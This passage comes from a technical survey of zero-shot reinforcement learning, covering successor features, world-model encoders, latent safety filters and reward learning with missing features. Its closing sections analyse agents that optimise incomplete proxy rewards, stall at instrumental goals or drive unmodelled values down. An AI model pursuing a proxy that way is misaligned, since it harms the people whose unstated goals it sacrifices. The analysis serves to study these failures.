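Here $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data in state $s'$. For a new reward, the agent computes a code and follows the matching policy:

$$z_r=\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}[\,r(s)\,B(s)\,],\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_aF(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

Multiplying the visits by the rewards and summing gives $F(s,a,z)^\top z_r$, the Q-value of $\pi_z$ for the reward $r$. When $z=z_r$, the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value under that same policy, so it is optimal. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the product is exact for every $z$, setting $z=z_r$ gives an optimal policy for every reward.

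Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that the product of $F$ and $B$ can be exact only if it has at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. The visits form a square table $M$ with one row and one column per pair. If $P$ is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, then $M=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$, up to a constant factor. This table is invertible, so its rank equals the number of pairs. A product of $F$ and $B$ with $d$ dimensions has rank at most $d$, so $d$ must be at least the number of pairs. The four-cell world has three actions and therefore 12 pairs, so it needs at least 12 dimensions. A robot with continuous positions and speeds would need infinitely many.

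If the representation has fewer dimensions than required, some non-zero rewards are encoded as zero. The agent then predicts a value of zero for every action, and the error grows without limit as the reward is scaled up. This is one way to see why a second result of Zheng and colleagues holds, that any representation below the required size gives arbitrarily large errors in the predicted optimal Q-values for some rewards.

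Di Ventura and colleagues nevertheless write that forward-backward representations can in theory represent any reward. Their error bound for the method has a term for the mismatch between the true visits and the product of $F$ and $B$, rather than for the part of the reward outside a span. In a maze of 104 cells, this mismatch was the method's largest source of error, and it shrank as they added dimensions. The total error was similar to that of successor features, so the method was still subject to the limit.

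Ollivier notes that the code $z_r$ is the same, up to a change of variables, as the weights from regressing the reward on the features $B$. In practice, then, the method represents a goal by projecting its reward onto these features, as successor features do. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues, 2026) therefore guarantees optimal policies only for rewards in the span of the learned features.

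### Which features are best

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) identifies which features an agent should learn if it can have only $d$ of them and stays close to an exploring policy $\pi_0$. The agent is penalized for departing from $\pi_0$, heavily enough that it makes only small changes. The result is exact up to an error of order $1/T^2$, where $T$ is the strength of the penalty.

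Ollivier considers three kinds of random reward: independent noise in every state, a single goal at a random place, and several rewards of random size and sign scattered over the states. The same features turn out to be best for all three. They depend on the advantage $A_r(s,a)$, which is how much better action $a$ is than the average choice of $\pi_0$ in state $s$ under the reward $r$. The best features are the reward patterns with the largest ratio

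$$\frac{\mathbb E[A_r^2]}{\mathbb E[r^2]}.$$

These are the patterns for which the choice of action matters most relative to the size of the rewards. The average squared error in the Bellman equation, a more familiar measure of fit, would not identify them. Ollivier proved that, for random noise or a single random goal, this error depends only on the number of features.

In a deterministic environment, the best features are the leading eigenfunctions of

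$$\Delta^{-1}+(\Delta^{-1})^*-(1-\gamma^2)(\Delta^{-1})^*\Delta^{-1},\qquad \Delta=I-\gamma P_{\pi_0}.$$

The operator $P_{\pi_0}$ replaces each value with its average after one step of the exploring policy, and the star marks the adjoint, which corresponds to running the process backwards. An eigenfunction is a pattern that an operator only rescales. If $P_{\pi_0}$ multiplies a reward pattern by $\lambda$, Ollivier's formula gives a ratio of

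$$\frac{1-\lambda^2}{(1-\gamma\lambda)^2}.$$

Consider a robot that wanders around a long ring of cells, stepping left or right at random, with a reward that depends on the cell it enters. If the reward rises and falls in a regular wave that repeats every $L$ cells, then $\lambda=\cos(2\pi/L)$. The ratios are:

| Discount factor | Repeats every 4 cells | Every 6 cells | Every 14 cells | Every 44 cells |
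|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 16.1 | 50.2 |

In a long wave, one step changes the reward very little. But a robot that has moved towards the good side stays closer to it for many steps, and with a discount factor near 1 all those steps count. In a short wave, one step changes the reward a lot, but the robot soon wanders across both good and bad cells and the difference averages out. The ratio is largest when $\lambda=\gamma$, so the best wavelength grows as the discount factor approaches 1.

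An older proposal uses Laplacian eigenfunctions, the eigenfunctions of $\Delta+\Delta^*$ with the smallest eigenvalues, which also vary slowly. They match Ollivier's features only if the exploring agent's movements look the same when run backwards, which is never the case when the state includes speed. In a 2023 comparison by Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, Laplacian eigenfunctions and forward-backward representations performed best on average. Ollivier suggests that they did so because they come closest to the optimal features, but gives no algorithm for learning those features.

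The penalty for leaving the exploring policy strongly affects which features are best. Ollivier's paper on the zero-shot loss drops this penalty and considers an agent that can reach any state and stay there. With random-noise rewards and a discount factor near 1, the best single feature is zero in all but two states. The agent goes to whichever of the two has the higher reward and ignores rewards everywhere else. Ollivier regards such narrow features as a sign that random noise is a poor model of the tasks people care about, and suggests training on a mixture of different kinds of reward.

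### Which human goals vary slowly

A feature varies slowly if it changes little from one step of the exploring agent to the next. Goals such as being on the warm side of a building or near the exit depend on features of this kind. So does keeping a vase intact, because a broken vase stays broken for a long time. However, Ollivier's theory assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state, so the exploring agent must sometimes break the vase and someone must replace it. The temperature of the kitchen robot's pan also changes slowly compared with the robot's movements, so it is a promising feature if the sensors record it.

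Many human goals depend on finer differences. Suppose the ring has 132 cells with a door at each, and the robot's features are a constant and the waves that go round the ring once or twice (five features, since each wave needs a sine and a cosine). If the owner wants the robot at door 50, the projection is a broad hump with its peak at door 50, and the robot goes to the right place. If the owner also wants it to avoid door 51, where a baby is sleeping, the reward is 1 at door 50 and −1 at door 51. The projections of these two rewards almost cancel, and their sum is highest near door 32, so the robot goes there, 18 doors away from door 50.

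Features chosen for random rewards are good on average over all possible rewards, but people don't choose their goals at random. For example, an original painting may hang next to a copy, so whether the robot is passing an original can change from one canvas to the next. A slowly varying feature would average out this distinction, even if the robot's owner cares a lot about it.

### Results from behavioural foundation models

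Researchers now call large agents of this kind behavioural foundation models. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, define one as an agent that learns from recorded behaviour without rewards and can then produce optimal policies for a large class of reward functions. Their model represents each goal with 50 numbers.

Adding features brings more goals into the span, but it also makes training harder. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, tested seven ways of learning features on ExORL, a benchmark of simulated robots that run, walk, jump or flip. The usual method trains the policies on random weights $z$. With this method, scores often fell rapidly above 100 features, and two of the three robots almost completely failed at 750 and 1,000 features. The robot's possible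 behaviours differ in only a few directions of the feature space. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to all of them, so most training rewards give nearly the same return whatever the robot does.

The remedy was to take the training weights from the recordings. The discounted sum of features over each stretch of recorded behaviour, rescaled to length 1, serves as a training goal. This raised scores by 20% on average with 50 features and kept them fairly stable up to 1,000 features. The average covers ordinary movements, which the robots' features are likely to describe well, so it is weak evidence about goals outside the span. Bendib and colleagues state that no choice of training goals can recover a reward outside the span, and that behaviours rare in the recordings may be poorly represented.

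Zheng and colleagues improved the forward-backward method in a different way. In the original, the networks must describe policies that depend on the networks, and in a small test problem, training struggled to converge. Their version learns $F$ and $B$ only for the policy that produced the recordings, then chooses the action with the highest value according to $F$ and $B$. This raised average performance by 24% across ten simulated domains. However, it improves the recorded policy only once, so the result may not be optimal even for a reward that the features fit perfectly, as Di Ventura and colleagues point out.

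The agent also needs good observations to identify its goal. When Jeen added noise to the observations given to $B$, a simulated walking robot identified the wrong task.

Hu and colleagues trained a forward-backward agent for a four-legged robot without any prior recordings. When the agent explored by pursuing random goals, its data covered few kinds of movement and its policies made the robot drag its feet. They then made the agent seek out movements it had rarely tried, and the resulting policies worked on the real robot without further training. But they corrected the foot-dragging with a separate, hand-designed reward for natural movement, which they added to every policy during training, so a user who asks the robot to walk forward doesn't have to specify how it should move its feet.

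When the projection gives a poor code, another option is to search for a better one. Bendib and colleagues did this for quality diversity, which looks for a large collection of good but different behaviours. They tried many codes in the environment, kept the best one for each type of behaviour and varied those further. On 18 tasks, this matched or beat methods that search directly over the weights of a policy network. Those methods scored close to zero on the hardest tasks, where rewards are rare. Searching helps when some code already produces the right behaviour. It wouldn't help in the four-cell world with two features, because every code there means left, right or no preference.

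### Beyond weighted sums

Autoregressive features, which Cetin, Touati and Ollivier introduced, calculate the code in stages. Ollivier gives the formulas

$$z_1=\mathbb E[\,r(s)\,\phi_1(s)\,],\qquad z_2=\mathbb E[\,r(s)\,\phi_2(s,z_1)\,].$$

The features in the second stage depend on the result of the first. In the four-cell example, $z_1$ could hold the weights on the constant and the position. If the weight on position is zero, $\phi_2$ could compare the middle cells with the ends, which separates the two opposite goals in the table above. If that weight is negative, $\phi_2$ could compare the first cell with the second, and the robot would find the second cell when asked. A fixed third feature can make only one of these comparisons.

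Cetin and colleagues proved that two stages are enough to produce any assignment of codes to rewards. The code still has a fixed length, so some rewards must share codes, but designers have much more freedom to choose which ones.

All these methods assume that the goal is a sum of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf et al., 2026) extends them to any goal that is a differentiable function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. Its simplest example has one state and two actions, and the goal is to take both equally often. No reward makes an even mixture better than every other policy, and the standard method may return only policies that always choose the same action.

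The method adds a bonus for randomness during training, so that the learned policies include random ones. For any goal of this kind, some code provably gives a policy as close to optimal as desired. The agent has to search for that code when it receives the goal.

The result covers the goal of a patient who must take exactly one tablet a day, which no Markov reward could express. If the patient takes a tablet with probability $p$ in the morning and $q$ in the evening, the chance of taking exactly one is $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. This is a differentiable function of how often the patient takes each action, and it is highest when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. However, the proof assumes that the product of $F$ and $B$ is exact, so they need as many dimensions as in the original theorem.

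## What learned world models keep and drop

A world model lets an agent simulate a new sequence of actions before taking it, whereas successor features only let the agent score policies it has already learned. The model combines an encoder with a predictor, which computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. The agent can compare plans by running the predictor for many steps.

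A goal defined over an agent's latent states can depend only on the information those states keep. Designers usually determine what is kept indirectly, by choosing a training signal. Most world models learn to predict reward and value, the next latent state, or the observations themselves.

### Predicting reward and value

MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, uses the first signal. Its predictor runs through a sequence of actions, and at each step the network estimates the reward, the value and a good policy from the latent state. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training compares these estimates with the observed rewards, with value targets and with the improved policies that a search through possible moves finds. The network never has to reproduce the board or the screen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)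 notes that the latent transitions have no target of their own. They only have to lead to latent states that give the right estimates.

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Take a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that gives every state a number. The Bellman operator adds the expected next reward to the discounted number that the agent can expect to find in the next state:

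$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\bigl[R(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\bigr].$$

A model is value equivalent to the environment for chosen sets of policies and functions if it gives the same result as the environment for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a door leads to a workshop or a garden with equal probability, and $v$ is 4 in the workshop and 8 in the garden. A model in which the door always leads to a kitchen where $v$ is 6 gives the same expected value, so it is value equivalent for $v$, even though the door never leads to the kitchen. If the owner later wants the robot in the garden, a plan based on this model will never use the door.

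Adding a second function that is 1 in the garden and 0 elsewhere rules this model out, because the function's expected value is 0 under the model and one half in the true environment. Grimm proved that as designers add policies and functions, the set of value-equivalent models shrinks until only a perfect model of the environment remains. With few functions, many wrong models qualify. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) treats this as an advantage, since a small network can ignore whatever the task doesn't involve and may perform the task better.

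MuZero's model has limits even for its original goal. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the model is poor at evaluating policies not encountered in training. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search is biased towards actions that its learned policy already rates highly, and the model is more accurate for those actions. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that adding a loss on predicted images made the model more faithful in the games Minipacman and Sokoban, but didn't fundamentally change what planning contributed.

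### Predicting the next latent state

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns by predicting the latent state that its encoder will compute from the next observation, so it needs no rewards or reconstructed images. An encoder that gives every observation the same latent state would make this prediction trivial, so designers add a second loss to prevent such a collapse. One common choice, SIGReg, pushes the latent states toward a standard Gaussian distribution.

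This second loss prevents total collapse, but the encoder can still lose particular directions of the state. These can include unstable modes, where a small disturbance grows unless a controller corrects it, such as the tilt of a pole balanced on a cart. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) proved that for some linear systems and data, an encoder can minimize both losses while discarding every unstable mode.

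The proof splits the state into an unstable part $x_u$ and a stable part $x_s$, which develop as follows under an action $a$:

$$x_u'=A_ux_u+\Delta x_s+B_ua,\qquad x_s'=A_sx_s+B_sa.$$

The stable part doesn't depend on the unstable one. Let the encoder keep only $z=F_sx_s$, where $F_s$ is an invertible matrix. Then

$$z'=F_sA_sF_s^{-1}z+F_sB_sa,$$

so the predictor can compute the next latent state exactly from the current one and the action. If $x_s$ has a Gaussian distribution, a suitable $F_s$ gives $z$ a standard Gaussian distribution, which also minimises the SIGReg loss.

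If the tilt grows by 10% per step, for instance, an initial tilt of 0.01 exceeds 1 after 50 steps. The latent state may stay close to zero throughout, and the problem doesn't show up in the training loss. Toso and colleagues proved that even a controller with access to all past latent states can stabilise such a system only if every mode that doesn't die out by itself affects those states.

Their repair, endpoint inverse dynamics, resembles Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's remedy for collapsing bisimulation encoders, in which a network infers one action from two successive latent states. In endpoint inverse dynamics, the network reconstructs a sequence of $H$ actions from the latent states at the start and end of the sequence. In a linear system, if the training actions vary enough and the reconstruction is exact, the encoder keeps every direction that the actions can reach within $H$ steps.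 Exact reconstruction is impossible when the action sequence contains more numbers than the latent state, so in practice the repair only encourages the encoder to keep these directions.

Toso and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated cart and pole with camera images. They built a simple controller from the model's behaviour near the upright position, and the repair raised its success rate over ten trials from 0% to 100%. However, two planners that optimised whole action sequences succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials without the repair, so the trained encoder had kept some information about the tilt. The proof shows that training allows an encoder to lose every unstable mode, but a trained encoder need not lose them all. The repair made a larger difference for planning with a simulated walking robot, which covered 9.15 metres on average with it and at most 0.66 metres without it.

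Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026) proved in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* that, under mild conditions on the number of latent dimensions, some minimisers of the latent-prediction loss drop an unstable mode no matter how many steps ahead the model predicts.

### Reconstructing observations

A model trained by reconstruction has a decoder, which turns predicted latent states back into observations. Lutkus and colleagues proved that this training preserves the unstable modes of a linear system if the model sees the full state, has enough latent dimensions and reconstructs a long enough sequence. If the encoder drops a mode that dies out, the resulting error also dies out and its average over $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, but the average error doesn't vanish if the dropped mode persists or grows. Reconstructing a single step is not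 enough, because for some systems no controller that stabilises the resulting model also stabilises the real system.

Lutkus and colleagues compared the two training signals on a simulated flexible arm with 20 sections and one unstable bending motion. The controller brought a bent arm back upright when it used the reconstruction model, but with the latent-prediction model the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds.

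In a linear version of the task, reconstruction over 20 or 40 steps produced a working controller in almost every run, but reconstruction over ten or fewer steps never did. Latent prediction almost always failed, except when the SIGReg loss used states from entire trajectories instead of a fixed Gaussian distribution. With that change, most runs with two or more steps succeeded. So whether a mode survives can depend on a detail of the loss that has no obvious connection to the goal.

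Training an encoder to reconstruct images favors the details that contribute most to the error, which may not be the ones people care about. A warning light that covers four pixels of a 64-by-64 image is only 0.1% of the picture, so an encoder with little capacity may reduce its error more by keeping the texture of the floor than by keeping the light.

### Safety constraints over latent states

A safety constraint is a goal of a simple kind, which is to stay out of certain states. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced latent safety filters to enforce constraints that are hard to write as formulas, such as not spilling the contents of a bag. The designer labels images as safe or unsafe and trains a classifier $\ell(z)$ on their latent states, with negative outputs for failures. The filter then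 learns a function

$$V(z)=\min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\mathbb E\bigl[V(z')\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

If the model is deterministic, $V(z)$ is negative when every available course of action leads to failure. The filter checks each action another controller proposes and, if the action would make $V$ negative, substitutes its own safest action. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution would only ensure that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

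That representation may be a poor basis for a new constraint. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets users specify a constraint with a picture of what the robot should avoid. Its filter compares the latent state of this picture with the robot's current one. Comparisons between the world model's own latent states were often uninformative, so Agrawal and colleagues trained another network to convert them into a form better suited to comparison. Such a network can make the information in a latent state easier to use, but it can't restore information that the latent state lacks.

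Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a constraint that depends on something a camera can barely see. A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to keep the wax at or below 72°C. One world model received colour images, and another received colour and infrared images. The main controller left the pan on the hotplate, so the safety filter had to lift it. In 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time. The colour-only filter let the wax overheat 85% of the time.

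Kim and colleagues also measured how much the images reveal about safety. Let $Y$ be the label "safe" or "unsafe", $X$ the image and $H$ the entropy. The score

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}=1-\frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the image removes. It is 0 if the image reveals nothing and 1 if it settles the question. They estimated a lower bound on this score with a linear probe on the encoder's output, and got 0.221 for colour images and 0.801 for infrared images. The probe's accuracy was 87% for colour and 97% for infrared, which makes the gap look much smaller. Most images were safe, so a probe could be right most of the time without recognising danger. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, the accuracies were 63% and 98%.

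The camera-only filter's low score only partly explains why it failed. On average it stepped in before the wax overheated, but its learned response was usually to leave the pan where it was. Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that also received only colour images but had to reconstruct infrared images during training. Its score was just 0.15, yet its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, without being able to judge how hot the wax was. It also stepped in earlier than the filter with infrared, and at more varied temperatures. A cautious agent can therefore satisfy a constraint that it can't evaluate accurately, though here its caution meant losing some useful heating.

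The second test measured a drawback of this kind. The robot had to tilt an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, without spilling any. A camera shows a spill once it happens, and the score for colour images was 0.962. But the camera can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. A touch sensor on the robot's finger gives some indication. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The model with touch did so only once.

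Kim and colleagues then adjusted each filter's threshold to allow about the same rate of spills, and both allowed spills in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, every pouring motion was safe, but the camera-only filter allowed only 18% of them, while the filter with touch allowed 60%.

### Missing from the observation or dropped by the encoder

A better encoder can't reveal whether an opaque bottle is full if the camera images look the same either way. But sometimes the observation contains the necessary information and the encoder drops it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, distinguish these cases by writing the feature map in two steps:

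$$\Phi(x)=E(g(x)),$$

where $g(x)$ is the observation of a state $x$ and $E$ is the encoder. If two states produce the same observation, they also produce the same latent state, so each fibre of $\Phi$ is a union of fibres of $g$. A second encoder that receives the same observation can separate states that only $E$ merges. States that $g$ merges require another source of information, such as a new sensor.

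Mootz and colleagues call a fibre contaminated for an action if the action is safe in one of the fibre's states and unsafe in another. By the constant-on-fibres rule, any filter that uses only the latent state and the action gives the same answer for both states, so it is wrong about at least one of them. However, trained encoders rarely map two images to exactly the same latent state, so recorded data would show no contaminated fibres even if the encoder had nearly erased an important difference.

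They therefore group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe recorded transitions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe transition. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe transitions, the overlap is

$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j>0}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Suppose one cell contains 40 safe transitions and no unsafe ones, a second contains 50 safe and 1 unsafe, and a third contains 10 safe and 9 unsafe. The overlap is $(50+10)/100=60\%$. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe transition has to reject the second and third cells, which contain 60 safe transitions. It can accept the first cell, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter has to reject.

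The overlap depends on the size of the cells, because a single unsafe transition counts against a whole cell, so it is most useful for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of cells. A trained classifier can make different decisions within one cell, so it may refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

Mootz and colleagues compared three safety filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball towards a goal and a block appears in a random place. The camera shows the block, but the ball's position and speed don't reveal where the block is. In the first design, the filter used the planner's latent states, which the encoder had learned without safety labels. In the second, the world model also learned to predict the safety labels. The third left the world model unchanged and gave the filter a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels.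 They set all three filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

They also built 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair differed only in the position of the block, and the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other.

| | Planner's latent state | Joint training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
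| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted when the block is the cause | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The filter on the planner's latent state classified both scenes in every pair the same way. The two latent states differed slightly, but the typical distance between them was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between unsafe scenes from different pairs. The separate encoder distinguished the two scenes in most pairs using the same images, so the planner's encoder had dropped the block's position.

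The planner's encoder was trained with the endpoint inverse dynamics of Toso and colleagues. That method rewards an encoder for keeping what the agent's actions change, and pushing the ball never moves the block. The block stops the ball when they touch, but this was apparently too weak a training signal for the encoder to record the block.

A filter can fail this way and still meet the 2% limit on average, because most unsafe actions would make the ball hit a wall even if the block weren't there. The filter can recognise many of those from the ball's position and speed, which keeps its average within the limit even if it accepts 15% of the actions that are unsafe only because of the block.

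Mootz and colleagues tested joint training in one environment, with one world model and one weight on the safety labels in the joint loss, so it may work better in other settings. A larger weight might have preserved more information about the block. The separate encoder succeeded because the designers already knew which events were unsafe and could label them. If the owner later cared about the block's colour, nothing in the encoder's training would have required it to keep that information.

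### What competence at many goals implies

Training on many goals might force an agent to keep more information about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent good enough at many multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. This applies even to agents not designed to contain one, because an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

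Suppose an observer wants to find the probability $p$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The observer asks the agent to take this action in this state 50 times and to choose between two goals: reaching $s'$ on at most $k$ attempts, or reaching it on more than $k$. The agent's first action commits it to one of the goals. The agent can't influence the result of each attempt, so it should choose the goal it is more likely to achieve.

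If $p=0.3$, the probability of at most 14 successes is 0.447 and the probability of at most 15 is 0.569. An optimal agent therefore switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches 15. The observer can divide 15 by 50 to get 0.3.

For an imperfect agent, let $\delta$ be the largest share of the best possible success probability that it loses on any of these goals, and let $n$ be the maximum number of steps in a goal. The error in the recovered probability $\hat p$ is then at most

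$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The goals in the example have 101 steps, one for the first action and two for each attempt, since the agent has to return to $s$ and then take the action and get the required result. With $\delta=0.1$ and $p=0.3$, the error is at most 0.068. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

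The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and chooses deterministically. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partially observable environments and to agents that choose at random, and shows that it holds even for agents competent at a smaller set of goals.

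The goals must take several steps, because Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next state without its choices putting bounds on any transition probability. The agent's model can also leave out rare events. If $p=0.001$ in the calculation above, the error bound is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability, so an agent could be competent at all these goals and still ignore an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts.

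The theorem requires competence at goals that mention the relevant states and actions, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent represents distinctions that none of its training or test goals depended on. Suppose a robot can visit the rooms of a building in any order its owner chooses, and a lamp switches on and off at random without affecting the robot's movements. If the states are the rooms, the theorem implies that the robot has learned an accurate model of how it moves between them. The robot can ignore the lamp and still satisfy every condition. If the states also include whether the lamp is on, the theorem applies only if the robot is competent at goals that involve the lamp, and the owner doesn't know whether it is.

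A new goal about the rooms themselves is easier, because the recovered model contains the information needed to plan for it. But the theorem only shows that the robot's policy contains this information. The robot may not use it when given a goal unlike those it was trained or tested on.

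## Reward learning when the agent lacks a feature people care about

Few people could write a formula for how they want a robot to carry their coffee, so robots often learn rewards from what people do. Someone may demonstrate the task, push the robot's arm to correct it, or choose the better of two movements. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward that best explains this behaviour.

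Most versions assume that the reward of a trajectory $\tau$ is a weighted sum $\theta^\top\Phi(\tau)$, where $\Phi(\tau)$ lists the total of each feature along the way. They also assume that people tend to produce better trajectories more often:

$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(\tau')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person follows the reward. At $\beta=0$ they act at random. In a comparison the sum has only two terms, and if one movement is better by 1 and $\beta=1$, the person picks it 73% of the time. For a correction, the robot works out the trajectory $\tau_H$ that the push implies and moves its weights towards the features of that trajectory:

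$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,[\Phi(\tau_H)-\Phi(\tau)].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) points out that these methods all assume people judge behaviour by the robot's features, when people actually judge it by the features they have in mind. If the robot lacks one of the person's features, the method still returns weights for the features the robot does have.

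### Where the missing weight goes

Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicine, and the nurses value speed but dislike noise. Their reward is $r=v-2n$, where $v$ is speed and $n$ is noise. The robot has a feature for speed but none for noise. It learns on carpet, where noise rises on average by 0.3 for each unit of speed, so $n=0.3v+e$, and the remainder $e$ is unrelated to speed. Substituting gives

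$$r=v-2(0.3v+e)=0.4v-2e.$$

The weight $w$ that minimises the average of $(r-wv)^2$ is therefore 0.4. In general, a known feature with true weight $\theta_1$ gets the learned weight

$$w=\theta_1+\theta_2 b,$$

where $\theta_2$ is the weight of the missing feature and $b$ is the amount by which the missing feature rises per unit of the known one. Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. The calculation is the same projection that an agent with successor features applies to a reward it has been given, but here nobody ever writes down the full reward, so nobody can check how much of it the features miss. If the robot learns from choices instead of numerical ratings, the variation in $e$ makes the nurses look less consistent. This shrinks the learned weight but, if $e$ is symmetric around zero, leaves its sign unchanged.

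On carpet, 0.4 is a good weight because driving faster helps on balance. The hospital then sends the robot to a tiled ward, where noise rises by 0.8 per unit of speed. The right weight there is $1-2\times0.8=-0.6$, so the robot should drive as slowly as it can, but its learned weight makes it drive as fast as it can. At a top speed of 2, the learned weight predicts a reward of 0.8, while the actual reward for the nurses is −1.2.

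More lessons on carpet would only bring the estimate closer to 0.4. Lessons divided equally between the two floors would give an average slope of 0.55 and a weight of −0.1, and the robot would then crawl along the carpet too. A known feature can stand in for a missing one as long as the relation between them holds, so the robot could do well on both floors without measuring noise if it had a feature for the type of floor and learned a separate weight for speed on each.

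This makes it hard to test whether a robot's features are good enough. Bobu, Peng and colleagues propose to score the robot's features $\phi_R$ by how well a linear map $F$ recovers the person's features $\phi_H$ from them:

$$-\min_F\sum\|F^\top\phi_R-\phi_H\|^2-\lambda\dim(\phi_R).$$

The last term penalises unnecessary features. On carpet, the hospital robot's best map predicts noise as 0.3 times speed, and the remaining error comes from $e$, so the robot scores well if $e$ is small. The sum should cover every possible sequence of states, including those on tiles, but a designer can compute it only for sampled situations.

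Even a little misplaced weight in a learned reward can do a lot of damage in tasks with several steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can wait at an instrumental goal, a state valuable only as a step towards the real goal. Reaching the real goal gives a reward of $M$ but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a long time. Suppose this period lasts 100 steps, and the learned reward wrongly gives the instrumental goal $M/20$ per step. Waiting then gives an average reward of $M/20$ per step, while going on to the real goal gives about $M/100$. The agent therefore waits forever and never reaches the real goal.

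### Optimising a reward that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simple model of an economy to examine how bad the outcome can get when an agent optimises an incomplete reward without limit. The world has $L$ attributes that a person values, and the person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s)\le0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot receives a proxy reward that rises with each of $J<L$ attributes and ignores the rest, and it eventually maximises this proxy.

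If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy ignores is at its lowest possible value there. If one of them were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

This need not be disastrous, since the lowest value may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition under which it is disastrous. Suppose that for every utility level $u$, the feasible states at least that good form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Then for every proxy of this kind and every level $u$, however low, utility eventually falls to $u$ or below, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some $u$, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can optimise without driving utility down in this way.

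Compactness roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Suppose two attributes satisfy $s_1+s_2\le0$ and utility is $-e^{-s_1}-e^{-s_2}$, so each attribute matters more the scarcer it is. At $(0,0)$ the utility is −2. A robot rewarded only for $s_1$ lowers $s_2$ as far as it can to raise $s_1$. If $s_2$ can fall to −3, utility ends at about −20, and if it can fall to −10, at about −22,000. If utility were $s_1+s_2$ instead, the same robot would do no harm, because each unit lost from $s_2$ would be offset by a unit gained in $s_1$.

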